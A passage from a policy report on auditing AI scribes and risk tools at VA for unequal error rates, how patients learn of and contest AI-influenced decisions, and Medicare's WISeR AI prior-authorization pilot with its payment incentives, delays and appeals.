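A new category in the reporting system would help VA find individual AI errors, but it would be a poor way to compare error rates between patient groups, because staff may report errors more readily for some patients than for others. The comparison is still worth making. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on AI scribes in emergency departments, warns that speech-recognition errors may make notes less accurate, particularly for underrepresented groups of speakers. If a scribe makes more errors transcribing veterans with strong accents, their records will be less reliable, and so will any risk score based on them.

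To find out, VA would need four kinds of data.

Labeling AI-drafted notes would let auditors detect unequal error rates between patient groups with far fewer notes. Suppose AI drafts 10 percent of all notes, and serious omissions remain in 4 percent of the AI-drafted notes for one group and 2 percent of those for another. Suppose also that 1 percent of the notes clinicians write themselves have serious omissions in both groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, auditors would need about 1,100 AI-drafted notes from each group if those notes were labeled. Without labels, they would have to compare omission rates across all notes, which would be 1.3 and 1.1 percent, and would need about 46,000 notes from each group.

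For written drafts, a log of overrides records the edits that correct or reject what the AI wrote. But these edits alone can mislead. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts for group A and 100 in 1,000 for group B, and clinicians fix 40 in each, the log would show 40 corrections for both groups, while 10 errors would remain in group A's records and 60 in group B's. VA therefore also needs its auditors to count the errors that clinicians missed.

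Outcomes include late diagnoses, emergency visits and deaths. They matter most to patients, but they are slow to appear and have many causes. A group that has trouble getting appointments may have more late diagnoses even if its notes contain no errors.

Data on patients' sex, age, race and rural residence would cover the gaps between groups that researchers have studied most often. Medical records are unlikely to include accent, but a patient's preferred language or need for an interpreter might be a rough substitute. VHA can also test for such gaps before it buys a product. Two of the five simulated appointments in the study by Reddy and colleagues included non-English accents, and some scenarios in an earlier test at VHA's simulation center involved a translator (*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*).

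VA still collects outcome data, and in May 2026 its Health Economics Resource Center announced updated data on hospital discharges and new resources for research on deaths. But VA had no labels on AI-written records when the Office of Inspector General did its review, and it has not announced any since. Labels are feasible, because VA has already added a field to its colonoscopy software for recording use of the detection device. They would have to work in both the old record system and the new one, which only 17 medical centers have so far.

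VA does not appear to have published any count of overrides for the scribe or the chat tools. Its researchers broke down the results of the colonoscopy study by sex, race and rural residence, so they had those data for the patients in it. It is hard to tell from public documents whether VA still collects race and ethnicity data for all its patients, or whether anyone there uses them to check for AI errors. OMB's current policy does not expressly require that check.

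If VA runs such checks, a simple random audit will not be enough. Only about 90 of every 1,000 AI-drafted notes would be for women, so auditors would need to sample extra notes for women and for smaller groups of patients.

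## How patients learn of AI use and contest decisions

Auditors look for errors across thousands of records, but a patient may know at once that something in her own care is wrong. She can then dispute a decision and ask a clinician to review it. OMB's policy requires federal agencies to offer this kind of human review for high-impact AI, along with a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

To contest a decision, a patient has to know there is something to dispute, find out the reason for the decision, get another clinician's judgment and, if that fails, appeal. Patients can drop out at any of these steps, and those who do won't always have the weakest cases.

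### Learning that a clinician used AI

Many Americans don't know whether AI was used in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In it, 16 percent said a provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure. Many of the 37 percent are probably mistaken, since about half of primary care doctors in a recent Gallup survey had used AI to review test results or images.

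Most people want to be told when AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey, 81 percent wanted to know if AI analyzed their scans or made a diagnosis, and 72 percent wanted to know if it took notes. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over its use. Twenty-five percent of adults with a postgraduate degree said a provider had used AI, compared with 11 percent of those with a high school diploma or less. Adults with more education may notice AI more often, or their doctors may use it more.

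VA's clearest promise of notice concerns its AI scribe. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the provider explains the tool at the start of a visit, and that the veteran can opt out or have it turned off at any time. Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, said a nurse asked him about the scribe and "didn't seem too happy" when he refused. Tim King, an Army veteran, had seen a mass email about it, but nobody had asked him about it at an appointment. King's clinicians may not use the scribe, so his account doesn't prove that VA broke its promise.

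Slaven's description doesn't cover a doctor who pastes a year of records into VA GPT, or a suicide-risk score that falls just below the cutoff. Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans told Military Times that veterans may learn little about how AI influenced their records even when a clinician makes the final decision. A veteran who knows that software drafted her note has good reason to check that it includes the chest pain she mentioned.

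Opting out can also leave a patient with a worse record than the AI scribe would have made. Helen Cooper, a Marine Corps veteran and retired VA nurse, said she would prefer AI to overworked staff who leave out what patients tell them.

### How the doctor's override affects patients' comfort

Patients are much more willing to accept AI when a doctor can overrule it. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes Gallup results released in November 2026 from 5,330 US adults. Fifty-six percent were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could change, but only 9 percent if no doctor reviewed them. The pattern was similar for two specific tasks:

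| Share of patients who are comfortable | Reviewing medical images | Choosing medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides and a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI decides with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Patients were about as comfortable with a doctor who can override the AI as with one who makes the decision herself. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the difference matters more than patients' comfort levels indicate, because a doctor who starts from the AI's answer may never form her own judgment.

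The wording of the question also matters. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), which draws on the June survey, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. Pew apparently didn't mention an override in that question. In another question, 47 percent were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did the final review, while 3 percent were open to AI doing so on its own.

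Gallup also found that only 36 percent of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson compares this with the 56 percent of patients who were comfortable and calls the difference a 20-point gap between doctors and patients. But the first figure is the share of doctors who made a prediction about their patients, and the second is the share of patients who were comfortable. The 36 percent of doctors were right, since 56 percent of patients is a majority.

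Trust in AI is lowest in some of the groups that unequal access would hurt most. Among lower-income adults, 25 percent told Pew that AI would improve patients' health and 41 percent said it would make patients' health worse. Among upper-income adults, the figures were 55 and 26 percent. The share of Black adults who expected worse health rose 12 points between 2022 and 2026, to 42 percent.

### Getting a reason and another judgment

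A doctor can usually give a medical reason for her decision, but she may not be able to explain the AI's part in it. A radiologist can point to the shadow that made her recommend a biopsy, but a risk score with 650 predictors is much harder to explain. A patient whom the software never flagged may not hear of any decision at all. To contest the delay, the man whose scan showed a brain bleed would have to learn that triage software had moved ten other scans ahead of his.

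A second clinician, like the first, helps most if she examines the evidence before she sees the AI's output. If two clinicians each caught 40 percent of an AI's errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 64 percent. If the second clinician saw the same output and the first one's agreement with it, together they could catch much closer to 40 percent.

VA's process for clinical disputes long predates its AI tools. A veteran who disagrees with a treatment decision can raise it with the care team or the hospital's patient advocate, then file a written clinical appeal. The hospital's leaders decide the appeal, and the regional network above them can review their decision. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disability benefits, does not decide medical questions such as whether a veteran needs an operation.

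This process suits a veteran whose doctor has refused her a scan, but it is less useful to one who doesn't know that a draft note left out a symptom. VA does not appear to have published data on how often clinical appeals involve AI, or which groups of veterans file and win them.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Patients in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model get a letter when a reviewer turns down their treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, began the model in January 2026. It covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and runs through 2031.

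Doctors in these states now need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which cover wounds. The software helps compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules, but it does not diagnose anyone. A mistake can keep a patient from getting a treatment that her doctor has already recommended.

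Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists a different contractor for each of the six pilot states: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. VA and Indian Health Service claims are exempt, but the pilot can affect a veteran who uses Medicare to see a private doctor.

#### From request to appeal

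CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a goal of automatic approvals wherever possible but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. This uses clinicians' time sensibly, because denying treatment to a patient who needs it does more harm than wrongly approving it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The doctor submits a request, and the contractor typically answers within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
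2. If the answer is no, the contractor sends the doctor a detailed explanation, with a copy to the patient.
3. The doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes. When she does, she can ask to speak with a reviewer who has expertise in the patient's condition.
4. To appeal, the doctor first has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. She or the patient can then use Medicare's ordinary appeals process.

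The last step is a serious obstacle because the doctor must warn the patient before treatment that Medicare may not pay, and she could owe the bill if the appeal fails. A patient without savings may be less able to take that risk than one with savings, and so may never get far enough to appeal. Resubmission avoids the risk, but the doctor's staff must have time to do it.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

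#### How the contractors earn money

CMS pays contractors for denials that stand, not for approvals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes a calculation that amounts to

payment = b × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where b is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area, d is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary, and q is an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed. If b is $1,000, d is 10 percent and q is 1, a denial earns $225.

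CMS says several safeguards discourage wrongful denials. It audits decisions, pays only once per patient for a given service, and can terminate a contractor for poor performance. Contractors pay for handling resubmissions and lose the payment if a denial is overturned. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for CMS's records on the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

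Suppose a contractor earns $225 for each of 200 correct denials, or $45,000. If it also wrongly denies 100 requests and doctors get 20 of those denials reversed, it earns another $18,000 from the remaining 80. A 10 percent penalty on the total leaves it with $56,700, which is $11,700 more than the correct denials alone would have earned, before the cost of resubmissions. If doctors get 80 reversed instead, it ends up with $44,550, slightly less than it would have earned from the correct denials alone. The incentive to deny is therefore strongest where doctors seldom contest denials.

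CMS's actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible," according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot.

#### Approvals, denials and delays

In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, further review reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Some of those refusals were probably due to missing paperwork rather than bad judgment by the AI or a clinician.

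The records EFF obtained show that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, private Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. WISeR targets services that CMS suspects doctors overuse, so a higher denial rate is expected and doesn't prove the denials were wrong.

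CMS records show that contractors in Medicare's WISeR prior authorization pilot missed the three-day target for many requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarizes hospital data showing that waits for treatment in Washington State rose from about two weeks to between four and eight. The office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, published the data, which came from 16 hospitals.

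Patients have also received less of the targeted care. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter published in JAMA in October. From January to June, back injections fell 15.0 percent and the other targeted services fell 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but left out, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the declines.

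The drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first three months to 9 percent in the next three, so some of the early drop may have been delayed care, or doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted. The drops in the other services barely changed. Neprash said the study couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

#### Complaints and replies

CMS has good reasons to worry about some of these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years, and a congressional advisory commission flagged kyphoplasty, a procedure for spinal fractures, as overused, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection. But the financial case rests mostly on skin substitutes, which made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion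 Medicare spent on the targeted services in 2024, according to a KFF finding cited by Financial Express. Many of the patients' complaints, however, concern back pain.

For years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a back injection. In February, his clinic told him on arrival that he needed approval, so he had to make the trip again, which meant 10 hours of driving in total. A patient who lived ten minutes from the clinic would have lost far less time because of the same rule.

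Doctors also describe denials that don't match their patients' records. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. Some doctors blame AI hallucinations, but a hurried human reviewer could make the same mistakes. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata, said he hadn't heard of any hallucinations and that 88 percent of requests with supporting clinical data are approved immediately.

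If AI did cause such errors, the required clinician review failed to catch them. Doctors have little way to check how thorough that review was. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* reports that when doctors asked Washington's contractor for the reviewer's name, specialty and time of review, it replied that they could ask its physicians about their backgrounds during a live call. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites Washington Post reporting that Arizona physicians spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange such a call and then waited weeks for it.

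Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the pilot, told KFF Health News that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care." He said contractors were clearing a backlog of payments to doctors. On the suspected AI errors, he said only that CMS appreciated feedback and would use it to help providers understand the process.

In the first three months, CMS also asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. According to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, the association's president called updates to the process an encouraging sign.

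Senate Republicans defeated an attempt this summer to end the pilot, and CMS's internal documents include plans to add more services. One 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities. Delays of several weeks would be much more dangerous for these than for most of the 13 services in the pilot now.

#### Who gets past a denial

Appeals in Medicare Advantage often succeed. A June letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), another critic of WISeR, cites a 2018 HHS inspector general report that found 75 percent of appealed denials were reversed. But the report also found that patients and providers appealed only about 1 percent of denials. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 75 percent rate can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed.

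A high success rate on appeal can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 100 patients in each of two groups, and 80 percent of appeals succeed in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 100 | 100 |
| Appeal | 30 | 10 |
| Win | 24 | 8 |
| Go without the treatment | 76 | 92 |

A report on appeals would show equal treatment even though three times as many patients in group A got their care back. The evidence on WISeR doesn't show whether this is happening, but it suggests that persistence matters. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes patients who won after their complaints went to a state attorney general and then to Congress. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington State who couldn't walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for approval.

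WISeR's exemption program could create its own gap in access. Doctors can skip the reviews if they submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period of up to a year and contractors approve at least 90 percent of them. A busy city pain clinic could reach 10 requests in a week. A rural doctor who submits six a year can't qualify even if contractors approve every one, so her patients will keep waiting for reviews that the clinic's patients avoid.

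CMS does not appear to have published WISeR results by race, income, disability or rural residence. According to DelBene's letter, it had released no comprehensive results as of June. Medicare's enrollment records include patients' age, race and address, so CMS could compare first denials, resubmissions, waiting times and final outcomes across many of these groups. It would also need to compare how many patients in each group received the treatments before and after January 2026, because a doctor who expects a denial may never send a request.
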